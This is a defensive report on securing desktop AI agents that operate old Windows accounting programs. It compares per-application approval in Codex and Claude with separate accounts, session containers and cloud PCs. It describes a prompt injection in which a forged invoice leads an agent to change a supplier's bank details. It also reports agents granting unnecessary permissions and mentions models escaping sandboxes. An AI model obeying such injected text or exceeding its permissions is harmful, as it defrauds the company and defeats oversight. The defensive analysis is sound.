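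Agents can also misread the screen. Microsoft puts the tool's success rate at about 80% for web tasks and about 35% for desktop applications, and mentions trouble with dropdown lists, date pickers and custom controls. The figures are undated and the newest models probably do better, but old Windows programs are full of these controls. If an agent enters an invoice dated 3 April as 4 March, the error is harder to find than an unfinished invoice, because the program will accept either date.

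Text on the screen can mislead an agent even when it reads every word correctly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that training and filters can make prompt injection less likely but may never eliminate it.

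A developer also can't simply tell an agent to ignore every instruction it finds. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often have to follow text they find while working, such as a tool's documentation. A supplier's record might contain a note instructing the clerk to put the purchase order number in the reference field, and an agent should follow it. An attacker's note could appear in the same place and in the same font. The two notes differ in who wrote them and in the instructions they contain, but an old program may not record who wrote a note.

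A clerk makes up for some of this by noticing odd requests. If an invoice asks for payment to a new bank account, an experienced clerk will phone the supplier. The accounting program doesn't require the call because its developers left that to the clerk. A model may also recognise a suspicious request, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Microsoft says that its tool isn't intended for making financial transactions. Entering draft invoices doesn't make a transaction, but the commands that affect payments may be one menu away.

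### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program that is led to misuse its legitimate access. It comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that kept statistics about its use in a file in its own directory. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file in which the compiler would save optional debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

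The customer couldn't have changed that file directly, and the compiler only followed its code. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to state which one it was using. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging information.

Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files and Tymshare might add more. It could reject every file in the directory, but some people had good reason to save output there. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler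 a capability for the output file, and a customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one on.

The clerk's agent is in a similar position. It acts with the authority of the clerk's login, but the text it reads comes from suppliers, customers and anyone else who can get a document into the invoice folder. If a line on an invoice causes the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the accounting program checks whether the clerk is allowed to do that, finds that the clerk is, and makes the change. As with the compiler, the checks work correctly, but none of them tests where the request came from.

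A programmer can redesign a compiler to keep two authorities apart, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they can't reliably separate their user's request from the text in front of them. He therefore recommends limits outside the model on what the system can do. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level while it processes information from that person. By that rule, if a supplier can't edit the company's payment records, an agent shouldn't be able to edit them while reading that supplier's invoice.

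The rule is hard to apply in an old program that can grant only a clerk's full permissions or none. The company can still use it to test an agent's access by asking, for each thing the agent can do, whether it would let the author of the least trustworthy document the agent reads do the same.

### How one program leads to others

The agent may be able to reach well beyond the accounting program even if the company approves no other application. Most Windows programs can open files or start other software, because people find this convenient.

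- A file dialog, the window for opening or saving something, is a small file browser. It normally shows any folder that the signed-in account can open, including folders that have nothing to do with accounts.
- A help menu may contain a link that opens the web browser, where the clerk may be signed in to other systems.
- A macro is a short program that a user can run inside an application to automate a task. It runs with the user's access and can often open files or start other programs.
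- An export command copies records into a file outside the program. The accounting program's roles don't apply to the copy, so anyone who can open the file can read it.

None of these features is a flaw, and the clerk may use all of them. But an application with a macro editor calls for the same caution as the terminals that OpenAI does not let Codex operate.

The company can't always remove the features. To attach an invoice scan, for example, the agent needs a file dialog. The company can limit which folders the account may open, and the dialog is then limited to the same folders. But if the agent uses the clerk's own account, the clerk also loses access to the other folders.

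### An invented example: the invoice desk

In an invented example, an accounts clerk has five applications on a Windows desktop: accounts, payroll, email and spreadsheet programs, and a web browser. The clerk's company wants an agent to enter draft invoices from scans that arrive in a shared folder.

The accounts program has 40 commands. The clerk's role allows 25 of them, and the server refuses the other 15, which include approving a payment. The agent's task needs 4: find a supplier, create a draft invoice, attach a scan and save the draft. The role therefore allows 21 commands that the task doesn't need, including changing a supplier's bank details.

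If the agent runs on this desktop with the clerk's login, it can reach all of the following:

| Part of the desktop | What the task needs | What else the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts program | 4 commands | 21 more commands, including changing a supplier's bank details and exporting the supplier list |
| Payroll program | Nothing | The staff records that the clerk can view |
| Email program | Nothing | The clerk's messages and contacts, and the ability to send email in the clerk's name |
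| Web browser | Nothing | Every site where the clerk is signed in, including the company's bank |
| Spreadsheet program | Nothing | Any workbook the clerk can open, and macros |
| Files and clipboard | The folder of scanned invoices | Every other folder the clerk can open, and anything the clerk copies |

In the accounts program alone, the agent doesn't need 84% of the commands available to it for its task. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger, because most of the 21 unnecessary commands could cause only inconvenience, while the one for bank details could cost the company a large payment. If the program enforced its roles only on the screen, some agent software might also be able to reach the other 15 commands, which would raise the total.

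Suppose an attacker sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with a line asking the reader to update the bank account on file. The agent opens the supplier's record, enters the new account number and answers Yes to the confirmation box. The accounts program accepts the change because the clerk's role allows it, and the log records the clerk's name.

No money has moved yet. A week later, a manager approves a genuine invoice from the same supplier for the correct amount, and the payment goes to the attacker. The company's bookkeeping won't reveal the theft. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction changes two lists by equal and opposite amounts, so comparing the totals exposes a slip in one of them. Here the totals agree because only the destination was wrong. The company will probably find out when the supplier asks why nobody has paid.

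## The case for working in the user's own session with approval for each application

The company with the invoice desk could leave the clerk's desktop as it is and have the agent ask the clerk before using each program. The clerk would allow the accounts program and refuse payroll. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer desktop agents that work this way on Windows.

### Why share the clerk's session

The clerk has already signed in to the accounts program and opened the folder of scans, so the agent can start at once. Nobody has to create an account for it, rent a machine or install the accounts program a second time. With an old program, the second installation could be the hardest part, because the installer may be missing or the licence may cover only one PC. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, one switch in Claude's desktop app is enough to share the session on Windows, while macOS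 users must also grant two system permissions.

The clerk is also in a good position to supervise the agent. Someone who enters invoices every day will probably notice when it opens the wrong supplier's record, and can stop it before it saves anything. Both companies let the user interrupt at any point.

Approval can limit the damage from prompt injection too. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to open payroll and copy the staff list. If the clerk hasn't approved payroll, the agent's software has to ask for approval, and a clerk who requested only invoice entry has an obvious reason to refuse. The limit holds even if the attacker has completely fooled the model, because the clerk, not the model, decides whether to grant access.

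### Codex on Windows

OpenAI released computer use for Codex on macOS in April 2026 and on Windows 11 on 29 May, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reports. The Codex app has since become the new ChatGPT desktop app on both systems, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

In that app, users choose which desktop applications the agent may operate. The agent can use those on the "Always-allowed apps" list without asking again, and users can remove entries from the list. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes these settings without restricting them to macOS, although it marks other steps as Mac-only. BestHub's *How Codex's New Windows Support Lets AI See Screens and Control Apps* also reports that Windows users are prompted for each application and can approve it for the session or choose "always allow".

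"Always allow" applies to later tasks as well as the current one. A clerk who chooses it while entering invoices has also approved the accounts program for any task next month. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a broader option that lets ChatGPT use any application. Turning it on removes the limit to chosen applications, though ChatGPT should still ask before doing anything critical if the general permissions stay at their default level, as the reviewer left them.

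Some accounts describe tighter control than OpenAI does. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* says that every action needs explicit approval. In its macOS documentation, OpenAI describes approval for each application and adds only that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions. So a company shouldn't assume the agent will ask before saving a change of bank details.

OpenAI also wrote its list of forbidden actions for macOS. Under that list, Codex can't automate terminals or itself, sign in as an administrator, or approve security and privacy prompts. The technology site Noqta reports that the bans on terminals and administrator sign-in also apply to the Windows release. Noqta is a secondary source, so a company that depends on either ban should test it on its own machines. Windows shows elevation prompts on its secure desktop by default, which provides a second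 safeguard for those prompts.

On Windows, Codex operates the active desktop and moves the user's pointer, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use*. It can't run in the background while the person uses the same session, so the clerk has to stop working on that PC until the agent finishes. Vaughan expects users to start a task and then follow it from a phone. The Mac version avoids this drawback because it can work in the background with its own cursor, as The Decoder reported at the April launch.

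Leaving the desk creates another risk. BestHub reports that Codex can't work on Windows while the screen is locked, so a clerk who goes to lunch must either stop the agent or leave the PC unlocked. If the PC is unlocked, anyone who walks past could use the accounts program under the clerk's name. For Macs, OpenAI provides a mode that lets Codex work after the screen locks. This mode covers every display while Codex works and locks the computer again if it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer.

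### Claude on Windows

Claude's desktop app prompts the user the first time Claude needs an application, and the user can allow access for the session or deny it. Approvals expire after 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. Users can also list applications that Claude must never use, and the app rejects requests for those without prompting.

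News reports described three levels of control, and Anthropic's own documentation confirms them. Each level applies to a category of application, and users can't change it. On the clerk's desktop, the levels would work out as follows:

| Level | What Claude can do | Anthropic's categories | On the clerk's desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | See the application in screenshots | Browsers and trading platforms | Web browser |
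| Click only | Click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts | Terminals and programming tools | None |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Everything else | Accounts, payroll, email and spreadsheet programs |

The levels put the tightest limits on programs for which Claude may have a better tool, such as the separate browser extension it can use for browsing. Anthropic says the levels steer Claude towards such tools. An old accounts program has no dedicated tool, so it falls under "everything else" and Claude gets full control of it. The clerk can't restrict payroll to view only. Claude also gets full control of a spreadsheet program, even though it can run macros.

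Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about trading applications. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers Claude's mode for office tasks, lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications as blocked by default, while the desktop documentation lists trading platforms as view only. Either way, Claude can't click in them.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns users to be especially cautious with computer use because Claude operates the screen "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". Cowork checks permissions before file operations and runs code in an isolated environment, but computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the applications on the screen.

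According to the page that gives the warning, Claude asks before it uses each application. The warning therefore seems to mean that after the clerk has approved the accounts program, clicks inside it don't go through the checks that a file operation would. For example, Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will ask before Claude clicks Delete in an accounts program.

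### Which component refuses

Because Windows doesn't separate ordinary programs of the same rank, other components have to enforce nearly all of these rules.

| Rule | Agent | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each application | Codex and Claude | The agent's software, following the user's answer |
| No automation of terminals or of Codex itself | Codex | The agent's software |
| No administrator sign-in or approval of security prompts | Codex | The agent's software; by default, Windows also protects elevation prompts |
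| View only, click only and full control | Claude | The agent's software |
| Blocked applications | Claude | The agent's software |
| Scan for signs of prompt injection | Claude | Anthropic's detection system |
| Avoid transferring funds, deleting files or entering sensitive data | Claude | The model |

A rule in the agent's software is much stronger than one in the model, because text on an invoice can't change the software. But the rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the software has to work out which program would receive a click before sending it. Claude's app reduces the chance of a mistake by hiding the user's other windows while Claude works.

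The software also can't control what an approved program does next. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email that opens Chrome even though the user never approved it. Claude's software can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. Opening some links is enough to carry out an action, such as confirming a request.

Approving each application also covers only what the agent does through the screen. Codex can run commands and edit files too, and OpenAI says separate sandbox and approval settings govern those actions. If those settings are loose, Codex might read a payroll export from a folder without opening the payroll program.

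Claude's training is the weakest of these limits. Anthropic says it isn't absolute and tells users not to rely on it as a substitute for blocking sensitive applications. But once the clerk has approved the accounts program, if the clerk isn't watching, only the training and the scan for prompt injection could stop Claude from changing a supplier's bank details.

### What one approval gives away

In the invented example of the invoice desk, suppose the clerk approves only the accounts program. The agent then can't operate payroll, email, the browser or the spreadsheets. This is a large improvement on giving the agent the whole desktop, and it costs the company nothing.

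Approval for each application doesn't limit what the agent can do inside the accounts program, where it still has the 21 commands that its task doesn't need. The forged invoice from the earlier example would still work, because the agent can enter the attacker's account number without leaving the accounts program.

According to Anthropic, prompt injection can succeed only if Claude reads material from outside the sources the user trusts and can take actions that could harm the user. Removing either condition makes an attack harder. The invoice job meets both, even with approval for each application, because suppliers write the invoices and the agent has to change records in the accounts program.

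The agent can also get information from programs the clerk didn't approve, through the screen and the clipboard. Anthropic warns users that Claude can see anything visible on the screen and advises them to close sensitive files first. Hiding other windows helps, but a payroll report embedded in the accounts program would still appear in a screenshot. According to OpenAI's documentation for macOS, Codex can interact with the clipboard in the application it is using. Programs in one Windows session share a clipboard, so if the clerk has just copied a salary from payroll, the agent could paste it into an invoice.

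Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* shows a better way to handle the clipboard, in a macOS version that runs in a terminal. The prompt lists clipboard access as an extra permission, so the user at least knows that Claude has asked for it. It also warns that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving shell access, which lets Claude run any command. On Windows, Claude's app gives extra warnings for terminals, File Explorer and Settings, but Anthropic doesn't mention any for programs with a macro editor.

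### Will the clerk keep reading the prompts?

A person who sees too many prompts may start approving them without reading. Vaughan names this as a risk of long Codex tasks but gives no data. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of agents on phones, cites research on privacy notices, phone permissions and browser warnings to argue that people grant too much access out of habit, poor understanding and trust in familiar applications. That research is old, however, and includes a 2013 field study of browser warnings in which Akhawe and Felt found that people heeded most warnings about malware and phishing.

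Nobody seems to have measured how people respond to a desktop agent's prompts. But approval by application produces few prompts, so fatigue may not be its main problem. A clerk who uses Claude for one program sees one prompt per session. Even if approvals expired after 30 minutes, the clerk would see only about 16 prompts in an eight-hour day. With "Always allow" in Codex, the clerk might be prompted only once.

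The timing of the approval is a greater weakness. The clerk approves the accounts program in the morning, before the agent has read anything suspicious, and is not asked again when the agent reaches the forged invoice later that day. More frequent prompts would give the clerk another chance to refuse, but would also make fatigue more likely.

### Agents that answer pop-ups themselves

Letting the agent answer the prompts could spare people from having to do so. The phone study, published in August 2026, tested how well agents do this. Researchers at universities in Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Tokyo gave agents ordinary Android tasks, such as setting an alarm. At the third step of each task, they replaced the screen with an artificial permission pop-up. The agent received both a screenshot and a text version of the controls, so bad decisions could not be due to an unreadable image.

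The researchers wrote four pop-ups for each application, ranging from necessary to risky. For the clock, the first asked to send notifications, which the alarm needed to alert the user. The others asked for the phone's location to update time zones, for contacts to share alarms with friends, and for the microphone so that the user could stop an alarm by voice. The agent should have allowed the first and either refused the others or left them to the user. Three independent experts judged all the pop-ups without seeing the agents' answers, and a majority agreed that the agent shouldn't approve any of the unnecessary ones.

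The main experiment combined 67 tasks in five applications with the four kinds of pop-up and four models, for a total of 1,072 trials. The researchers then repeated it with two changes to the agents' instructions: a short reminder to ask whether the task required the permission, and a checklist that ended with an order to deny anything not strictly necessary. The table shows how often each model granted necessary and unnecessary permissions.

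| Model | Original instructions: necessary / unnecessary | Short reminder: necessary / unnecessary | Checklist: necessary / unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |

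Under the original instructions, even the most cautious model granted about a quarter of the unnecessary permissions. The checklist almost eliminated these grants but also made the agents stop granting many permissions they needed. The short reminder worked much better for Gemini and Qwen, which still granted most of the necessary permissions. In a smaller test on calendar tasks, Doubao made no mistakes with a checklist, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But no set of instructions worked well for every model.

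The agents' decisions also depended on the name of the requesting application, which should have mattered less. During a calendar task, they granted a request that appeared to come from the calendar in 26 of 32 trials. When the researchers changed only the application's name, to PiMusic, a music player, the agents granted the request in none of 32 trials.

In another test, the calendar requested access to contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense. The agents allowed this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task, but in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have trusted a request more when it named the application they were working in. The study involved no attackers, but an attacker might exploit this by putting the accounts program's name on a fake dialog.

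These percentages don't apply to Windows. The study used a single agent framework, five Android applications and artificial pop-ups, and OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5. On Windows, unlike Android, an ordinary desktop program can usually open the user's files without asking. Most importantly, a person, not the agent, answers the application prompts in Codex and Claude, so the study provides no evidence that those prompts fail.

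The research gives a good reason to keep the agent from answering permission requests. The researchers suggest separating doing a task from approving permissions, although they did not test this. The ban on Codex automating itself helps enforce that separation. Claude's terminal version does something similar on macOS by leaving its own window out of the screenshots.

Neither product separates the two inside an approved application. The agent will meet dialogs there for enabling macros, overwriting a file or posting a batch, and it will often answer them itself. The tendency to approve whatever blocks the task could plausibly appear there too. A company can test this with harmless copies of its own program's dialogs, including some the agent should refuse.

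### The developers' advice and its cost

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge most of these problems, and both ask the user to make up for them. OpenAI advises users to give Codex one clear target at a time, to keep sensitive applications closed unless the task requires them, and to stay present for payments and passwords. It recommends "Always allow" only for applications the user trusts Codex to operate automatically in future.

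Anthropic recommends starting with low-stakes tasks and watching Claude's work. It tells Cowork users to switch to manual approval for sensitive accounts or where a mistake would be hard to undo. It also says users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including actions in their desktop applications.

This is sensible advice, but following it removes much of the benefit. If the clerk has to watch the agent enter invoices all day, and can't use the PC in the meantime, the company saves almost no labour. Checking the finished drafts instead would be quicker, but it would catch a changed bank account only if the clerk also checked the supplier's record.

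Anthropic goes further and strongly discourages using the feature at all to manage financial accounts, process medical information or work in applications that contain other people's personal information. That covers much of the work that old Windows programs do, including in most accounts packages, patient record systems and insurance claims systems. Computer use also isn't available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, so a clerk would need an individual subscription.

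Approving each application separately is still reasonable for an occasional job that a person can watch from start to finish, such as copying a dozen product descriptions out of an old stock program. The clerk is there anyway, and a mistake is easy to correct. For the invoice desk, the company would need to keep the agent away from suppliers' bank details even when nobody is watching.

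## The case for giving the agent its own account, session or machine

Codex and Claude work under the clerk's account, so the company can't take access away from the agent without taking it away from the clerk. The company could instead give the agent its own account, with a separate session on the clerk's PC or a separate machine in a data centre. Microsoft is building this separation into Windows, and Microsoft and AWS rent out machines for agents.

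### What the company gains

The agent only has to enter invoices, while the clerk sometimes has to correct a supplier's bank details or look something up in payroll. If the agent has its own account, the company can give that account access to the folder of scans and the accounts program, but not to payroll, the clerk's email or the browser in which the clerk is signed in to the bank. Someone might still use an invoice to trick the agent into trying to open a payroll file, but Windows would refuse because the agent's account doesn't have permission.

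A separate session limits the agent more firmly than the application prompts in Codex and Claude. When the agent shares a session, its software has to work out which program will receive each click. An agent in its own session has no payroll window to click unless somebody opens payroll there. Microsoft also backs the boundaries between users and between sessions with security updates, which it doesn't do for UIPI.

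A separate account also makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the clerk's. If the company has turned on file auditing, Windows will log the agent's account when the agent deletes a scan, so the clerk won't have to prove who did it. If the agent starts making mistakes, an administrator can disable its account while the clerk carries on working. The clerk can also use the PC while the agent runs, because an agent in another session has its own pointer and keyboard input.

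Finally, separation can contain damage to the machine. If the agent opens a malicious attachment, the attacker's code starts with the agent's access instead of the clerk's. If the agent runs on a remote machine, the company can discard the whole installation afterwards.

### Agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft announced agent workspace, its first feature for ordinary PCs that gives an agent its own account and desktop. It reached Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, that November. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's applications. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights, and a contained desktop where it can work while the person uses the PC.

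According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default. An administrator has to turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC. Each agent has its own account and workspace, so access that the user grants to one agent doesn't automatically pass to another.

At first, once an administrator had turned the feature on, an agent could request read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview builds prompt the user for consent by default, and the user can set each agent to "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". These options cover the six folders as a group, so a clerk who wants to share one scan in Documents may also expose a bank statement in Downloads.

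The invoice desk doesn't need any of the six personal folders. Agents can also receive access to specific shared folders, so the company could refuse access to the personal ones and share only the folder where scans arrive. It should also check old permissions, because the agent's account can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, and somebody may have shared one that way years ago.

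Applications are harder to restrict. By default, an agent in the workspace can use every application installed for all users of the PC. Microsoft's solution is to install applications only for particular users or agents, but many old installers don't offer that choice. If the payroll program is installed for all users of the clerk's PC, the agent can start it but would still have to get past any payroll password.

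The accounts program could have the opposite problem, because some older programs save their database connection or licence details in the profile of the person who set them up. If this one does, it will be unconfigured when the agent opens it from a new account, and the company might have to repeat a setup that nobody has done for fifteen years.

Early versions also had trouble treating the agent as a second user. Windows wouldn't sleep during an active Copilot conversation, and someone shutting down the PC could see a warning that another person was still using it. On some company PCs, Windows failed to remove management profiles for agent accounts after the agent had finished, a problem Microsoft was working to fix in late 2025.

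Agent connectors are small servers that give agents access to a program's data or functions. Windows can run these in a separate session under an agent account too, and Microsoft says they can reach only approved resources by default. Without that limit, an agent confined to one folder might use a connector that still had the clerk's full access.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) apply the same idea more widely. An administrator turns on agent workspace in Settings, whereas MXC is a toolkit that developers build into their agents. A company normally gets MXC by choosing a product that supports it.

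The developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations an agent needs, and the container enforces it. Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The policy lets it change the site's files but only read the live server's configuration. The agent might reasonably decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, but the container should block the change, and the agent can't rewrite the policy to allow it. Microsoft's reason is that "an agent cannot be its own security authority".

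Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container. Process containers are the lightest and suit code that a model has just written. Session containers give the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard. The other two are containers for Linux tools and an experimental type based on small virtual machines. In June, Microsoft justified the experimental type by citing research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes, which makes hardware separation more attractive for risky work.

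An agent that clicks through an old accounts program needs a session container, which provides a separate desktop. A process container doesn't, though it could stop code written by the agent from reading payroll files. Microsoft doesn't recommend a separate session for every agent. For coding assistants, it describes keeping the agent in the user's session and running only its tools and code in containers.

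### Finding the right permissions

A policy for an old program will probably be wrong at first. The program may write to an undocumented temporary folder or check a licence file on a forgotten server. If the policy omits one of these, the program may fail with an error message that doesn't identify the cause.

MXC has three modes to help developers with this:

- Enforcement mode blocks anything the policy doesn't allow.
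- Learning mode blocks the same operations but records each refused attempt in a report.
- Permissive mode lets the operations through and records them, although other Windows protections still apply.

A developer could start in permissive mode, see what the program uses, write a policy, test it in learning mode and then enforce it. During the permissive stage, the agent can do things that the finished policy would forbid. The company should therefore test with invoices it wrote itself, since a real one might contain an attack.

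Clubic reports that on Windows these records are available only for process containers. The company with the accounts program needs a session container, so it would have to find missing permissions with Windows' own auditing tools or by trial and error.

Central control is also incomplete. Clubic says that administrators will soon be able to use Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, to add their own restrictions to process containers. In June, Microsoft also described Intune rules for session isolation. Until these controls are available for the product a company has chosen, it will depend more on the agent's developer to write a sensible policy.

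### Can an agent use a graphical program in a session container?

In June 2026, Microsoft said that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which don't give an agent a desktop to operate. Microsoft also classed the session type as experimental at that stage, and it required a test build of Windows.

Session containers now appear to let agents use graphical applications. Clubic's account of the October release says that they have a graphical environment and let agents interact with applications during long tasks. IlSoftware.it likewise presents them as the choice for agents that need a graphical interface. According to the minimum builds it lists for Windows 11, session containers need a somewhat newer build than process containers on 24H2 and 25H2, and the same build on 26H2.

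These are press descriptions, and neither is a test of an agent in a twenty-year-old program. Before relying on a session container, a company should check that its program opens there, that the agent receives a usable screenshot, and that the agent's clicks reach the right control.

The company also needs an agent that uses session containers for its screen work. According to IlSoftware.it, Microsoft lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the products that support MXC, with Claude Code to follow. But a product can support MXC by putting only the code it generates in a process container. GitHub's sandbox for Copilot restricts processes and files, according to notes on MXC by the blogger dSebastien. When Codex's computer use was released on Windows in May, it operated the person's active desktop. The company therefore can't tell from a vendor's claim of MXC support which session the agent clicks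 in.

Opinions differ on how much to trust the new layer. In the June preview, Microsoft warned that some of the policies its toolkit generated were too permissive. It removed its general warning about the preview on 6 October, the day before the stable release. dSebastien notes that none of the containers changed when Microsoft removed the warning, and still treats MXC more as protection against accidents than against a determined attacker.

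Some programmers on the discussion site Hacker News also doubted the quality of the code, and one claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. These criticisms justify caution about MXC's policies. They are weaker reasons to doubt the separation between Windows accounts, which is much older than MXC and which Microsoft has long treated as a security boundary.

### A machine the agent borrows

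Windows 365 for Agents moves the agent off the clerk's PC altogether. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes shared pools of Cloud PCs that agents borrow for one task at a time. At the invoice desk, this would work roughly as follows:

1. An administrator sets up a pool of Cloud PCs with the accounts program installed, and uses Intune to manage the settings.
2. When a batch of scans arrives, the agent checks out one machine from the pool.
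3. The agent signs in with its own identity and enters the invoices by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes.
4. If it gets stuck, a person can take control of the machine, deal with the problem and hand control back.
5. The agent checks the machine in, and another agent can use it.

Microsoft can bill by use under this arrangement, so a company that enters invoices for two hours a day doesn't have to pay for an idle machine overnight. The company also doesn't have to leave a clerk's PC unlocked.

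Each agent has a Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an identity in Microsoft's cloud directory of accounts. The agent proves this identity with cryptographic credentials, so it has no password for an attacker to steal or for it to type into a fake sign-in page. Administrators can tell its actions from a person's in the audit logs. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* reports that companies can make these identities more restricted than human ones. A new agent has a clerk's accumulated access only if an administrator grants it.

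Microsoft says that a disposable cloud machine limits the impact if an attacker compromises the agent. This is a good argument about malware, because an infected Cloud PC doesn't contain the clerk's files and the company can replace it without interrupting the clerk's work. But checking a machine in for reuse may not wipe it, so the company should find out whether downloaded files, clipboard contents and open sign-ins remain when the next agent checks it out.

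The argument is much weaker for protecting the company's financial accounts, because the supplier records are on a server. If the agent changes a supplier's bank account number, the new number stays in the database even after the company destroys the Cloud PC. The most expensive mistake at the invoice desk would be in that database, which a disposable machine doesn't protect.

AWS's pharmacy demonstration has the same limit. The agent worked on an Amazon WorkSpaces desktop rather than a pharmacist's own PC, but that separation wouldn't have stopped it from placing an order for the wrong patient.

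Renting a separate machine also doesn't guarantee a separate identity. AWS promotes using existing Active Directory identities on these desktops. A pharmacy could create an Active Directory account for the agent with little access, or it could assign the agent a pharmacist's account. In the second case, the agent runs on another machine but still has the pharmacist's access and acts under the pharmacist's name.

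### Reaching a server in the company's own building

Many old programs store their data on a server on company premises, which a machine in a data centre can't normally reach. In November 2026, Microsoft previewed a way for agents on its Cloud PCs to use such servers. It relies on Kerberos, a sign-in system that Windows networks have used since 2000. A central Kerberos service issues encrypted tickets that prove a user's identity, so servers don't need the user's password.

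If the agent needs a scan from a file server in the office, the process is roughly this:

1. The agent user, an account that belongs to the agent and has no password, signs in to the Cloud PC.
2. The Cloud PC obtains a Kerberos ticket for the agent user on the strength of that sign-in.
3. When the agent opens the scans folder, Windows uses this ticket to request a second one, which is valid only for the file server.
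4. The file server decrypts the second ticket and creates an access token with the agent user's identity and groups.
5. The server compares the token with the folder's existing permissions, as it would for an employee, and opens the folder or refuses.

The old server needs no special support for AI agents. It receives an ordinary ticket and applies rules that an administrator may have written in 2009. For the invoice desk, the administrator would add the agent user to the permissions for the scans folder and give it no access to payroll. The server that holds the payroll files would then refuse any attempt by the agent to open them, whatever happened on the Cloud PC.

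Existing permissions are also the main weakness of this method. Administrators tend to open folders to large groups and forget to close them. If the agent's account belongs to one of those groups, it can open every folder shared with that group. Before connecting an agent, the company should sign in with a test account in the same groups and see what it can open. The company may also find folders that some employees shouldn't be able to open.

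Kerberos also controls access to the server, not to individual buttons in a program. If the accounts program has its own list of users and passwords, a ticket may get the agent only as far as the program's sign-in window.

### What each arrangement separates

| Arrangement | Separate account | Separate desktop | Separate machine | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex or Claude on the clerk's desktop | No | No | No | Codex released; Claude in research preview |
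| Agent workspace | Yes | Yes | No | Experimental |
| MXC process container | No | No | No | Generally available |
| MXC session container | Yes | Yes | No | Generally available |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally available; on-premises access in preview |
| Amazon WorkSpaces for agents | If the company creates one | Yes | Yes | Generally available |

For a small firm with one PC and an occasional batch of invoices, a session container would be the cheapest way to get real separation, if its agent supports one. A Cloud PC costs more but makes sense when several agents run all day or when they open attachments from unknown senders.

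### A separate desktop is still a desktop

Even a new Windows machine has a browser, a file manager and PowerShell. The agent's browser won't be signed in to the company's bank, which is a considerable improvement. But if the agent can read the supplier list and open any website, an attacker could try to get it to copy the list to one.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026) quotes Gidi Cohen, who worries more about agents misusing data in systems that the company doesn't fully see or govern than about another clever jailbreak. Separation doesn't help much against such misuse, since the agent has permission to use the data. The company would also have to restrict where the agent can send the data, for example by allowing network connections only to the accounts server. It could also deliver the accounts program without a desktop.

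Separation also makes the agent harder to watch. On the clerk's own screen, a person might see it open the wrong supplier. In another session or data centre, it works out of sight, which is most of the appeal. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* distinguishes attended from unattended work. Being able to take control at any moment helps only if someone is watching. A company that plans to run the agent overnight should choose its permissions assuming that nobody will step in.

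### Whose name the old program records

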